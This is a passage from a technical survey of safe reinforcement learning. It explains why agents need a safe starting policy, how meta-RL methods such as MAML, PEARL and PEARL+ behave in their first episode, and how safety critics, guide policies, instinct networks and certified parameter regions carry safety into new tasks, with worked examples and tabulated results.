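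No algorithm can remove this dependence in general. Ni and Kamgarpour construct families of tasks in which any algorithm that reliably returns a feasible, nearly optimal policy needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as $\xi^{-2}$. This holds even if the algorithm can sample any action in any state and doesn't have to explore safely. If the margin $\xi$ is zero, as it must be when the budget is zero, the formulas give no finite number of samples.

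The formulas describe hard cases, and small problems can be much easier. Ni and Kamgarpour ran DOPE+ and LB-SGD on ten versions of a 7 by 7 grid, giving both methods a feasible policy to start from, and both stayed within the budget throughout.

### Why the agent needs a safe starting point

Every method here that guarantees safe exploration needs some prior knowledge of what is safe. OptPess-LP and DOPE need a safe policy. SafeMDP needs a set of states known to be safe, a limit on how quickly safety can change from one state to the next, and a model of where actions lead. Berkenkamp and colleagues' method needs a controller that works near the goal and a rough model of the system. Moldovan and Abbeel's method needs a prior belief accurate enough to find a way back to the starting state. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration "hopeless" unless the agent starts in a safe location.

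Even the best learning algorithm needs such knowledge. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons. In one possible world the left button causes harm with a cost of 1, and in another the right button does. If the agent's first policy presses the left button with probability $q$, its expected cost is $q$ in the first world and $1-q$ in the second. At least one of these is 0.5 or more, which is at least ten times a budget of 0.05. No learning algorithm can prevent this, because the agent chooses its first policy before it has any data, and it can find out which button is harmful only by pressing one.

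A third button that does nothing would solve the problem, but only if the designer knows that doing nothing is safe. It usually is safe for a rover on flat ground, but not for a helicopter in the air.

An agent also needs more than a safe starting point to learn safely. SafeMDP needs safety to change smoothly between neighbouring states. Otherwise, it could not use measurements in safe states to judge their neighbours, and it could never leave its starting set. OptPess-LP does not need smoothness because it is given the highest possible cost of a step and has some spare cost budget. Without smoothness or spare budget, an agent can stay safe only by repeating what it already knows to be safe.

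Safe exploration requires pre-adaptation safety, because its definition includes $\pi_1$, which in a new task is the prior policy. The methods in this section assume that this policy is safe. If the corridor robot moves to a building where the long route has a crash probability of 0.1, its trusted starting policy has twice the permitted cost from the first episode. To restore the guarantee of OptPess-LP, the designer has to find a starting policy that is also feasible in the new building, and has to do so before the robot has driven there.

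## Why can an agent trained to adapt fail in its first episode, and can training prevent it?

Training in many other buildings could give a robot a safe starting policy for an unfamiliar one. Meta-RL already trains agents on many tasks, but usually so that they learn a new task quickly, which doesn't require the first attempt to be safe.

The two aims conflict when a robot has to cross a building by a left corridor, a right corridor or a long way round. In half of all buildings, the left corridor always ends in a crash and the right one is clear, and in the other half the reverse is true. The robot can't see which kind of building it is in. A clear corridor gives a reward of 10 and the long way gives 6, while a crash gives no reward and has a cost of 1.

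A robot that picks a corridor at random crashes in half of its first episodes. Either outcome reveals which corridor is clear, so the robot never crashes again and earns 10 in every later episode. A robot that always goes the long way never crashes, but it learns nothing about the corridors. Over ten episodes, the robot that guesses earns 95 on average and the cautious one earns 60.

Let $\pi_0$ be the prior policy and $J_c^i(\pi_0)$ its expected cost in task $i$. Pre-adaptation safety requires

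$$J_c^i(\pi_0) \le d \quad \text{for every task } i$$

The policy $\pi_0$ is the same in every task because the agent has no data yet. The weaker requirement limits only the average across tasks, so that $\mathbb{E}_i[J_c^i(\pi_0)] \le d$. In the two-corridor building, taking the long way meets both requirements even with a budget of zero, but other families of tasks may have no policy that is safe in every task.

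### Which episodes count in training

Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe the objectives of most meta-RL methods with one formula. The agent spends a trial of $H$ episodes, numbered from 0, in one task. Training maximises the total reward from episode $K$ onwards, averaged over tasks:

$$\mathbb{E}_i\left[\,G(\tau_K) + G(\tau_{K+1}) + \cdots + G(\tau_{H-1})\,\right]$$

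Here $G(\tau_k)$ is the discounted reward in episode $k$. If $K$ is above zero, the agent can explore in the earlier episodes without losing any reward that counts. Beck and colleagues note that this encourages more risk-taking.

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) is a well-known method that usually leaves the first episodes out. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, designed it to find initial parameters $\theta$ from which one or a few ordinary learning steps lead to a good policy. In each training task, the algorithm runs the initial policy for some episodes and uses them to estimate the gradient, the direction in which a change of parameters raises the reward fastest. It then takes a step of size $\eta$ in that direction:

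$$\theta_i' = \theta + \eta\, \nabla J_i(\theta)$$

Next, it runs the adapted policy in the same task and adjusts $\theta$ to maximise the sum of $J_i(\theta_i')$ over the training tasks. The episodes under the initial policy are used only to calculate the step, so their reward isn't part of this sum. Beck and colleagues give $K = 1$ and $H = 2$ as the simplest case.

In the two-corridor building, this objective rewards guessing. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per route, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its score, and $\eta = 1$. If the robot starts by choosing each corridor half the time, one exact gradient step makes it take the clear corridor 99% of the time. If it starts by taking the long way 95% of the time and each corridor 2.5% of the time, the same step makes it take the clear corridor only 2.6% of the time, because the change in a route's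 score is proportional to the probability of choosing that route. After the step, the guessing robot earns 9.9 and the cautious one 6.0. The MAML objective is therefore higher for the initial policy that crashes half the time than for the one that crashes 2.5% of the time. A penalty for crashing would not reverse this ranking, because these crashes happen before the gradient step and the objective counts only the reward earned after it.

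Recurrent meta-RL adapts to a new task without changing any parameters. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) used recurrent neural networks, which have an internal memory that changes with each input. In RL², an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the network, which then learns about each new task through changes in its memory. The network receives the current state, its last action and reward, and a signal that marks the end of an episode. Its memory carries over between episodes of the same task and resets for a new task.

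RL² counts the reward from the whole trial, so $K = 0$ and training does shape the first episode. Duan and colleagues tested it on small, randomly generated decision problems. Over the first 10 episodes, RL² earned a total reward of 156.2, and the best hand-designed method earned 150.2. Over 100 episodes, four of the hand-designed methods earned more than RL². Duan and colleagues suggest that RL² does well early on because it learns to stop exploring sooner.

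But training that counts the first episode does not by itself make that episode safe. If each crash in the two-corridor building carries a fine of $\lambda$, the robot that guesses earns $5 - \lambda/2$ in the first episode and 10 in each later one. This beats the long way whenever

$$\lambda < 8H - 10$$

With trials of two episodes, any crash penalty above 6 makes the robot cautious. The penalty must exceed 70 for trials of ten episodes and 790 for trials of a hundred. The corridors are equally dangerous in each case, but a longer trial gives the robot more time to benefit from what it learns by crashing. Experimenters also set penalties for purposes other than safety. In a maze that Duan and colleagues used, the agent lost 0.001 for hitting a wall and 0.04 for every time step, so forty collisions were penalized as much as one time step.

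Recurrent agents have a safety advantage because they can react during an episode. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot cook that has to learn which objects in a kitchen are hot. A MAML agent may touch a hot stove several times while it collects data for its gradient step, whereas a recurrent agent can learn never to touch a hot surface more than once. A recurrent agent can also respond to warnings, such as a wheel that starts to slip before the robot falls. Reacting doesn't help in the two-corridor building, where the agent gets no warning before it crashes.

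### PEARL and its random first guess

PEARL (probabilistic embeddings for actor-critic reinforcement learning) separates working out which task the agent is in from acting in it. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues introduced the method in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019). The overview *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a landmark and a common benchmark for other algorithms.

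A PEARL agent represents the task by a latent task variable $z$, a short list of numbers whose meaning emerges in training. The policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ chooses an action $a$ based on the state $s$ and $z$, so the same network can behave differently in different tasks. The agent infers $z$ from its context $c$, the set of transitions it has observed in the task so far. Each transition $c_n$ consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

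A neural network called the context encoder converts each transition into a bell curve over possible values of $z$, with mean $\mu(c_n)$ and variance $\sigma^2(c_n)$. PEARL multiplies these curves together:

$$q(z \mid c) \;\propto\; \prod_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}\bigl(z;\; \mu(c_n),\, \sigma^2(c_n)\bigr)$$

The product is another bell curve, and it gets narrower with each transition. For example, if two transitions give means of 1 and 2, each with a variance of 0.5, their product has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. The order of the transitions doesn't affect the product. The resulting distribution over $z$ is the agent's belief about the task.

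Before the agent has any data, there is nothing to multiply, so PEARL uses a fixed prior, the unit Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 for each number in $z$. In a new task, the agent draws $z$ from this prior and keeps it for the whole first episode. After each episode, it adds the episode to its context $c$ and draws a new $z$ from $q(z \mid c)$ for the next one. Rakelly and colleagues describe each draw as a hypothesis about the task, which the agent tests by acting as if it were true. In the two-corridor building, the agent picks a corridor as though it knew which one was clear.

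The random draw helps PEARL explore. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to find an unmarked goal on a semicircle and got a reward only when it was near the goal. PEARL began to adapt after an average of five episodes. A version that replaced the distribution over $z$ with a single value could not solve the task, because it could not commit to one direction for a whole episode and then try another in the next. A wrong guess only wasted time in this experiment, but exploring this way causes crashes in tasks where a wrong guess is dangerous.

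PEARL trains the encoder together with an actor, which is the policy, and a critic $Q(s, a, z)$, which estimates the future reward after an action. It builds on soft actor-critic, an algorithm that can learn from stored data and adds an incentive for varied behaviour. For each training task, PEARL takes a sample of recent transitions as context and draws $z$ from $q(z \mid c)$. It then updates the actor and the critic on a separate sample of stored transitions. The encoder learns to minimise the critic's error plus a penalty:

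$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(q(z \mid c) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, 1)\bigr)$$

The KL divergence, which Constrained Policy Optimization uses to limit policy changes, here measures how far the inferred distribution is from the prior. Penalizing this divergence discourages the encoder from storing details in $z$ that the agent doesn't need.

PEARL's actor therefore learns only from values of $z$ inferred from data on the current task. The agent also uses draws from the prior to collect data during training, but the actor's loss doesn't measure how well it behaves with those draws. The KL penalty pulls the inferred distributions towards the prior, which reduces the mismatch between them but doesn't remove it. For example, suppose $z$ is a single number and the encoder places buildings with a clear left corridor around $-1$ and those with a clear right corridor around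 $+1$, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. About 42% of draws from the prior are then more than two standard deviations from both centres, where the actor has had little practice. A PEARL agent can fail in its first episode because $z$ represents either the wrong task or no task that the actor has learned.

The original evaluation of PEARL could not reveal either problem because Rakelly and colleagues measured returns only after the agent had two episodes in its context. By this measure, on six simulated walking and running problems, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer training samples than earlier methods, and it improved the final return by 50% to 100% in five of the six.

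### How PEARL+ trains the prior policy

*Improved Robustness and Safety for Pre-Adaptation of Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) modifies PEARL so that training also improves behaviour before adaptation. Its example is a self-driving car that leaves the factory with one default setting, its prior policy, and then goes to cities and countries with different driving habits. The car has to drive well even while it is learning the local habits.

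Their method, PEARL+, adds a second term to the reward that the policy maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}_i\Bigl[\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid c)}\bigl[R_i(z)\bigr] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{z_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\bigl[R_i(z_0)\bigr]\;\Bigr]$$

$R_i(z)$ is the expected total reward in task $i$ when the policy receives $z$. PEARL already maximises this reward for inferred values of $z$. The new term, weighted by $\alpha$, is the reward that the agent would earn with $z_0$, a random draw from the prior, as in its first episode. Because $z_0$ contains no information about the task, the new term favours actions that do well on average across tasks.

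PEARL+ also has a second critic, $\tilde{Q}(s, a, z_0)$. The value of an action depends on what the agent will do next, and the agent may act quite differently with a random $z_0$ than with a $z$ that describes the task. The second critic estimates values for the random case. Its errors don't affect the encoder, which PEARL+ trains in the same way as PEARL. The training loop works as follows:

1. In each training task, the agent starts with an empty context, draws $z$ and runs an episode. It stores the data, updates its context, and repeats this several times.
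2. For each update, the algorithm samples a context and a separate batch of stored transitions from the task. It draws $z$ from the encoder's distribution and $z_0$ from the prior.
3. It updates the encoder and the original critic using $z$, and the second critic using $z_0$.
4. It updates the policy to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}}(z) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}}(z_0)$, where each term is the usual actor loss of soft actor-critic.

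In a new task, PEARL+ follows the same procedure as PEARL.

The policy receives a value of $z$ without any indication of whether it came from data or from the prior, so it has to respond to that value the same way in both cases. Suppose the robot in the two-corridor building receives $z = 1$. If the value came from data, the right corridor is clear and the robot should take it. If it was a random draw from the prior, the right corridor is as dangerous as the left and the robot should go the long way.

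We can calculate the effect of $\alpha$ in this example by keeping the encoder fixed as above, with centres at $-1$ and $+1$, setting a fine of 100 per crash, and letting the robot choose the best route for each $z$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the robot crashes in 35% of first episodes, and once it has the data to identify the clear corridor, it takes that corridor 99% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it crashes in 18% of first episodes but takes the clear corridor only 80% of the time once it has that data. When $\alpha$ is above about 0.23, it always takes the long way, even with that data.

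PEARL+ avoids this conflict if some behavior is safe in every task and still lets the agent adapt. For instance, a walking robot may be able to keep its balance at any speed and adapt only how fast it goes.

### Failures before and after adaptation

Wen and colleagues call a policy safe if it does not lead to a state that the designer has defined as unsafe. They require a prior policy to have a violation rate of at most 0.1%, which limits the probability of violation rather than an expected cost. They tested PEARL+ in three simulated problems. In Walker, a two-legged robot has to walk at a speed that differs between tasks. In Ant, a four-legged robot has to move at a speed and in a direction that both vary. An episode fails if the robot enters an "unhealthy" pose, for example by falling or jumping.

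In the third problem, a car has to merge from a ramp onto a highway. The traffic has 30 to 50 vehicles per kilometre and moves at 50 to 70 miles per hour. The driver behind the merging car slows down only if the gap is large enough, according to a model with parameters fitted to video of real traffic. For example, a driver at 28 metres per second behind a merging car at 25 metres per second gives way only if the gap is at least about 7.7 metres.

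The table gives the share of episodes that ended in an unhealthy pose or a crash after the agent had collected 0, 1, 3 or 5 episodes of data in the new task. In fine-tuning, the simplest baseline, a trained agent just continues to learn in the new task.

| Problem | Episodes of data | Fine-tuning | MAML | PEARL | PEARL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0 | about 0% | 2.00% | 60.7% | about 0% |
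| Walker | 1 | about 0% | 1.67% | 2.9% | about 0% |
| Walker | 3 | 1.11% | 2.67% | 0.7% | about 0% |
| Walker | 5 | 1.67% | 1.33% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Ant | 0 | 13.3% | 3.33% | 33.3% | about 0% |
| Ant | 1 | 13.1% | 6.67% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Ant | 3 | 12.7% | 6.67% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Ant | 5 | 13.9% | 3.33% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Highway merge | 0 | 14.5% | 19.0% | 27.48% | about 0.04% |
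| Highway merge | 1 | 14.8% | 15.3% | 0.86% | about 0% |
| Highway merge | 3 | 14.1% | 18.3% | 0.12% | about 0% |
| Highway merge | 5 | 13.7% | 19.7% | about 0% | about 0% |

Before it had any data, PEARL failed more often than every other method in all three problems. One episode of data removed most of these failures, and after five episodes PEARL was as safe as PEARL+ and safer than MAML and fine-tuning. Someone who compared the methods only after five episodes would see no reason to prefer PEARL+.

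Leaving the first episode out of the training objective doesn't always make that episode dangerous. In Walker, MAML's initial policy failed only 2% of the time, perhaps because it has to be within a few gradient steps of policies that walk well. Fine-tuning, which has no special preparation for new tasks, also hardly ever failed in Walker before it had data from the new task.

Wrong guesses about the task are also unlikely to explain a failure rate as high as PEARL's 60.7% in Walker, because a robot that walks at the wrong speed can still stay upright. It seems more likely that many random values of $z$ don't correspond to any speed the actor practised, so the robot can't walk competently with those values.

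In the merge problem, the car can observe much of what differs between tasks. Its inputs include its own speed and the relative positions and speeds of the four nearest vehicles, from which it can work out how fast the traffic is moving and roughly how dense it is. One fixed policy can therefore respond to most of the variation, as it can in Safety Gym, where the robot can sense the obstacles.

Wen and colleagues also assessed near misses by calculating how hard the following vehicle would have to brake at the moment of merging to avoid a collision. If a vehicle at 28 metres per second is 10 metres behind one at 25, it must slow by about 8 metres per second each second, which is close to an emergency stop. At 30 metres, the figure is about 2.7. Across 1,000 simulated merges before adaptation, PEARL produced more high-risk cases than PEARL+.

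### Whether PEARL+ meets its own standard

The crash rate of 0.04% in the merge problem is within the 0.1% standard, but rates were higher in other experiments in the same paper. In an ablation study, which removes or changes parts of a method to see what each contributes, Wen and colleagues tested PEARL+ without the second critic and with second critics of two sizes. They trained each version four times. The table gives the average return before and after adaptation and the failure rate before adaptation. After adaptation, the failure rate was about 0% for every version.

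| Version | Ant: return before, after | Ant: failures before | Merge: return before, after | Merge: crashes before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 45.5, 106.4 | 33.33% | −33.4, 67.3 | 27.84% |
| PEARL+ without second critic | 92.5, 151.3 | about 0% | 42.5, 54.2 | 0.74% |
| PEARL+ with large second critic | 109.3, 166.1 | about 0% | 58.1, 69.5 | 0.86% |
| PEARL+ with small second critic | 104.3, 163.8 | about 0% | 56.5, 70.1 | 0.86% |

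Failure rates are much the same with and without the second critic, so nearly all of the improvement in safety comes from the added reward term. The second critic mainly raises the return. In the merge problem it also makes training more consistent, since one of the four runs without it got stuck with a poor policy. The crash rate of 0.86% before adaptation is more than eight times the limit Wen and colleagues set, although they conclude that PEARL+ is safe both before and after adaptation, with or without the second critic.

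Another experiment varied the weight $\alpha$ in the merge problem. With $\alpha = 0$, PEARL+ optimises the same objective as PEARL.

| $\alpha$ | Crashes before adaptation | Crashes after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 0% | 11.8% |
| 1 | 0.5% | about 0% |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | about 0% |
| 0.01 | 35.0% | about 0% |
| 0 | 37.5% | about 0% |

Only $\alpha = 5$ meets the standard before adaptation, but the car crashes in 11.8% of episodes after adapting. Wen and colleagues report that such a large weight prevents the agent from adapting. This would explain a low reward, but not why crashes increase from about zero once the agent has data. Perhaps the random draws dominate training, so the policy is trained too little on the values of $z$ that the encoder infers.

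Wen and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.1$ for all three problems, although the crash rate before adaptation is then 2.5%, 25 times their limit. Setting $\alpha = 1$ lowers the crash rate to 0.5%, but they found that it could impair learning during adaptation. For a car on a public road, a designer might well accept slower learning to get a fifth as many crashes.

The failure rates are uncertain. PEARL's crash rate before adaptation in the merge problem is about 27% in two of the experiments and 37.5% in the third. Some of the Ant results, such as 3.33%, 6.67% and 33.3%, are multiples of one in thirty, so they may come from as few as 30 episodes. If so, an agent that had no failures in 30 episodes could still have a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. An engineer would need about 3,000 episodes without a failure to show with the same confidence that the rate is below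 0.1%.

PEARL+ puts a large penalty for crashes and unhealthy poses in the reward, with no separate cost or budget. The prior term averages this reward over tasks, so a high reward in common tasks can outweigh crashes in a rare one. Suppose the right corridor is clear in 99 of 100 buildings. Taking it in the first episode then earns $9.9 - 0.01\lambda$ on average, which is more than the long way earns unless the fine $\lambda$ is above 390. With a smaller fine, the policy that maximises the prior term crashes in every first episode in the rare building.

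The experiments also mostly don't test the example of the car sold abroad, because the test traffic came from the same ranges of speed and density as the training traffic, and the simulated drivers all followed the same rules for giving way. Wen and colleagues suggest that other meta-RL methods could use the prior term too. For MAML, this would mean adding a weighted reward from the initial episodes to the reward after the gradient step.

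### A budget for every episode

Later methods put limits on harm in place of penalties. Ni and Kamgarpour allow violations during training in a simulator but not in the new task, and *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) requires the agent to meet the safety constraints in every state it visits. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, give every episode in the new task the same cost budget, including the first:

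$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G(\tau_k)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[G_c(\tau_k)\right] \le d \;\text{ for every episode } k$$

Here $K$ is the number of episodes in the new task, and $G_c(\tau_k)$ is the total cost of episode $k$. The method, SCARED, adapts without changing its parameters, as RL² does. The agent chooses each action from its full history in the task and the cost it may still incur in the current episode. During training, a single Lagrange multiplier sets the penalty for exceeding the budget, and it rises according to the episode that exceeds the budget most. The penalty applies only to episodes that exceed the budget, so a very safe tenth episode can't compensate for a dangerous first one.

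Moeini and colleagues prove that if this procedure settles and the problem has no duality gap, the resulting policy is feasible and optimal, but they don't prove that it will settle. They tested SCARED in simulations that included a 9 by 9 grid with hidden obstacles (25 in one example). The agent could perceive only its own position, so it had to find the obstacles by running into them. The obstacles were mostly near the centre of the grid in training and mostly near the edge in the tests. With budgets of 1 to 10 collisions, the highest number of collisions in any episode closely followed the budget, and nearly all episodes stayed within it. The agent also collided less as it gained experience. A version of MAML with a penalty for collisions did not adapt safely with high reward in any test environment. The comparison did not include PEARL+.

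A budget for every episode makes the first episode safer, but it doesn't always reduce the total harm. With a budget of 0.05 in the two-corridor building, the robot can try a random corridor with probability 0.1 in its first episode and otherwise go the long way. If it hasn't yet tried a corridor, it can try one with probability 0.11 in the second episode, 0.125 in the third, and so on up to certainty in the tenth. The probability of a crash is then 0.05 in each of the ten episodes, which meets the budget. But the probability that the robot crashes at some point is still 50%, the same as if it had tried a random corridor in the first episode. To lower that probability, the robot must either give up on finding the clear corridor or get some evidence about which one is clear before it goes in.

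## Can safety learned in earlier tasks be carried into a new one?

A robot can learn things from other buildings that hold in every building, such as how fast it can take a corner without tipping over, but it can't learn from them which of two corridors is clear in a new one. PEARL+ builds the general knowledge into the policy itself. Other methods put it in a separate component, which can restrict or correct the policy while it learns the new task.

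### Critics that predict failure

A safety critic estimates how likely an action is to lead to a violation. It does the same job as the table of risks in a probabilistic shield, but it learns its estimates from experience, so the designer doesn't need a model of the environment.

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, introduced SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), which learns a critic in one task and uses it in another. The designer supplies a signal $I(s)$ that equals 1 in a failure state, such as a fall, and 0 elsewhere. A failure ends the episode. The critic learns to satisfy

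$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + \bigl(1 - I(s)\bigr)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\bigr]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that follows. If $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ were 1, this would be the probability of ever failing. The default in the experiments was 0.7, and the agent rejected actions with a value above 0.1. With these settings, a fall that is certain to happen in three steps has a value of 0.34, and one that is certain to happen in seven steps has a value of 0.08. The critic can therefore accept an action that makes a fall unavoidable, provided the fall is at least seven steps away.

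SQRL first trains the policy and the critic together, in a simulator or another setting where failures are acceptable. The critic learns from runs in which it has already filtered out the riskiest actions. If it learned from the poor policy at the start of training, it would rate even careful actions as dangerous, because poor actions followed them. In the new task, the agent samples several actions from its policy, discards those the critic rates as too risky, and picks one of the rest. If all are too risky, it takes the least risky one. A Lagrange multiplier also penalises risky proposals, so the policy gradually learns to propose safer actions.

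Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent uses in the new task keeps its discounted failure probability within the threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that a safe action always exists, and that any action that can cause immediate failure does so with a probability above the threshold. It also assumes that the pre-training data cover every state and action the agent will meet in the new task. Even with that coverage, the critic's estimates come from the pre-training environment, so they are correct in the new task only if actions have the same effects there.

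SQRL was tested on three simulated problems. In the first, an agent with noisy movements could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way round. It fell in 1% of cases while learning. In the second, a four-legged robot that had learned to run at 0.3 metres per second had to reach 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, while a robot trained with the same learning algorithm but no critic fell about three times as often. In the third, a robot hand had to turn a cube further than it had in pre-training. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but the agent without a critic performed the task better, so the critic was probably too cautious.

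*Recovery RL* (2020) learns about violations from previously collected data and uses two policies. A task policy pursues the reward, and a recovery policy takes over to steer the agent back to safety when the critic rates the task policy's proposed action as too risky. In six simulated problems, the method traded off violations against successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than earlier methods, and in an obstacle-avoidance task on a physical robot, 3 times more efficiently.

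In *MESA*, Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out that SQRL and Recovery RL both need earlier data from the environment where the agent will work. Their own method is for environments whose dynamics have changed, for instance because a walking robot has lost power in one joint. The same states still count as failures, but different actions now lead to them.

MESA applies MAML to the critic instead of the policy. It uses datasets recorded under different dynamics to learn initial parameters that a few gradient steps can turn into a good critic for a new environment. It takes these steps on a small dataset from the new environment, trains a recovery policy on the same data, and then proceeds like Recovery RL.

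In five simulated problems, MESA reduced violations by up to half. The advantage was clearest for two running robots with a disabled joint. It was small in two navigation problems, where a single critic trained on the pooled datasets did nearly as well. Luo and colleagues suggest that safe behaviour in those problems hardly depended on the dynamics. CARL, which adapts by planning around its own uncertainty, did best in one of the navigation problems but made little progress in the other. MESA also worked under some changes that were absent from its training data. When trained only on joints that had failed completely, it still had fewer violations than the pooled critic when joints kept between 50% and 95% of their power.

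However, the small dataset from the new environment has to contain violations, because the critic learns from them what is dangerous. Luo and colleagues collected 40,000 steps with a random policy for each of the two running robots, including about 2,400 violations for the first and 11,200 for the second. The published violation counts exclude this phase. A quarter of the data was enough for the first robot, but at the same rate that would still include about 600 violations, and the results got worse with an eighth. A company may have accident logs from similar machines, but for a robot that has just lost power in a joint, the data has to be collected by letting it fall.

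### Guides and instincts

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) transfers a complete policy, called the guide, which can show the agent what to do, whereas a critic can only reject actions. The method, SAGUI, trains the guide in a controlled environment that has the costs of the later task but not its reward. The guide gets a reward for moving as far as possible at each step while keeping its cost within the budget, so it learns to explore widely and safely. One guide can serve many tasks with different goals.

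In the new task, a second policy, the student, learns to earn the reward. The student starts each episode. At the first step that incurs a cost, the guide takes over and stays in control until the episode ends. The student also learns to imitate the guide, because training adds a bonus to its reward:

$$r(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{guide}}(a \mid s)$$

The weight $\beta$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the safety constraint, so the bonus matters most while the student is unsafe. If the guide would choose one action with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.01, the student gets $3.9\beta$ more reward for choosing the first.

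Yang and colleagues prove that the guide is feasible in the new task if the available actions are the same, the new budget is at least as large as the old one, and the guide's observations are enough to determine the expected future cost of each action. A guide that meets these conditions would be safe in its first episode, but an untrained student starts the episode and acts freely until something goes wrong. This can work with a budget that allows several units of cost per episode, but it offers no protection when a single violation is unacceptable.

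The experiments used three Safety Gym environments, from a simple robot with one fixed hazard to one with eight hazards that changed position every episode. SAGUI stayed within the budget throughout training in all three. Only one other method did the same, and it had access to an expert policy for the target task. When Yang and colleagues let the student collect all the data, it exceeded the budget early in training. When the guide collected all the data, training was safe but the student did not learn a safe and optimal policy.

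Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, use a component that can take over partly as well as completely. Their instinct network observes the state $s$ and the policy's proposed action $a_P$. It outputs an action of its own, $a_I$, and a number $m$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the policy's action goes through:

$$a = m\,a_P + (1-m)\,a_I$$

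They first train a policy to reach goals in an environment without hazards. They then freeze this policy, add hazards, and train the instinct to keep it out of trouble. At each step, the instinct gets the reward

$$(1 - 100h)\,m \times 15r$$

where $h$ is 1 inside a hazard zone and 0 outside, and $r$ is the progress towards the goal. If the robot gets 0.01 closer to the goal under the policy's full control, the instinct gets 0.15 outside a hazard and $-14.85$ inside one. If the instinct takes over completely, $m$ is 0 and it gets nothing, so it has a reason to intervene only near hazards. The formula has an odd flaw, because a robot that moves away from its goal inside a hazard zone earns the instinct a positive reward. This may seldom matter in practice, since the frozen policy mostly heads for the goal.

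In the new task, the trained instinct protects a new policy that starts out acting at random. In one test, the robot had to press four buttons in the right order while avoiding eight randomly placed hazards. Over ten training runs of about 64,500 episodes each, the median number of steps inside a hazard zone was 608, or roughly one per hundred episodes. The finished policy earned slightly less reward than policies trained without an instinct because it moved more carefully. In a second task, where the robot had to get through a grid of 20 hazards to push a box to its goal, the instinct prevented almost all collisions.

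The robot had separate hazard sensors that worked the same way in every task, so the instinct could recognise a hazard wherever it was. If the new task had contained a kind of hazard that these sensors didn't detect, the instinct would have had no signal to react to.

### Why a safe initial policy is not enough

Yang and colleagues tested a simpler approach, in which one policy is trained to be safe and then trained further on the new task. They pre-trained Constrained Policy Optimization and a Lagrangian method on the guide's exploration task, then gave them the new reward. Starting from a safe policy did not make either method safer in the new task and may have made them worse. Yang and colleagues think the agents struggled to adjust to the new reward. This was clearest for the Lagrangian method, which also started with estimates of future reward learned from the old reward.

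Grbic and Risi got a better result from pre-training. Their pre-trained policy had far fewer collisions than a policy that started from scratch, but many more than the policy with an instinct. In the task with the grid of hazards, its collisions still rose sharply at the start of training. In both studies, a policy that had learned to be safe did not reliably stay safe once it began to learn something else.

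Safety learned in earlier tasks can be lost partly because a neural network uses the same parameters in many situations. Suppose a delivery robot drives fast with probability $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, where the score is $b + c$ near people and $b$ in empty halls. Earlier training set $b = 0$ and $c = -3$, so the robot drives fast near people 5% of the time. The new task takes place in empty halls and rewards speed. Training raises $b$ to 3, and the robot now drives fast there 95% of the time. Although $c$ hasn't changed, the score near people has risen to 0, so the robot will drive fast near them 50% of the time.

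Machine learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the earlier task. Here it would penalise an increase in $b$. But a large enough reward for speed can outweigh any fixed penalty, just as it can outweigh a fixed penalty for harm.

### Updates that stay inside a certified region

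In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) replace the penalty with a hard limit. Their method, SafeAdapt, finds a region of parameter values where every policy is safe in the old task (the "source task") and keeps all later updates within that region.

The designer has to label every state and action in the source task from which the next state could be unsafe. A state with at least one unsafe action is safety-critical. Anisimov and colleagues assume that the deployed agent always takes its most probable action, so a policy is safe if that action is safe in every critical state. A computer can test this by adding up the probabilities of the safe actions. If there are $M$ of them, it is enough that

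$$\sum_{a \text{ safe}} \pi(a \mid s) > \frac{M}{M+1}$$

With two safe actions, for example, their probabilities must sum to more than two thirds. At least one of them then has a probability above one third, while the unsafe actions together have less than one third.

To cover a whole region, the method passes ranges of parameter values through the network, which gives guaranteed limits on the score of each action. An optimiser then looks for the largest box around the source parameters $\theta_{\text{source}}$ in which the condition holds for every critical state. The box allows each parameter to move by its own amount $\alpha_i$ in either direction. The calculated limits are wider than the true ones, especially for large networks, so the box may leave out many safe policies.

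Training on the new task uses ordinary gradient steps. After each step, the algorithm moves any parameter that has left the box back to the nearest edge:

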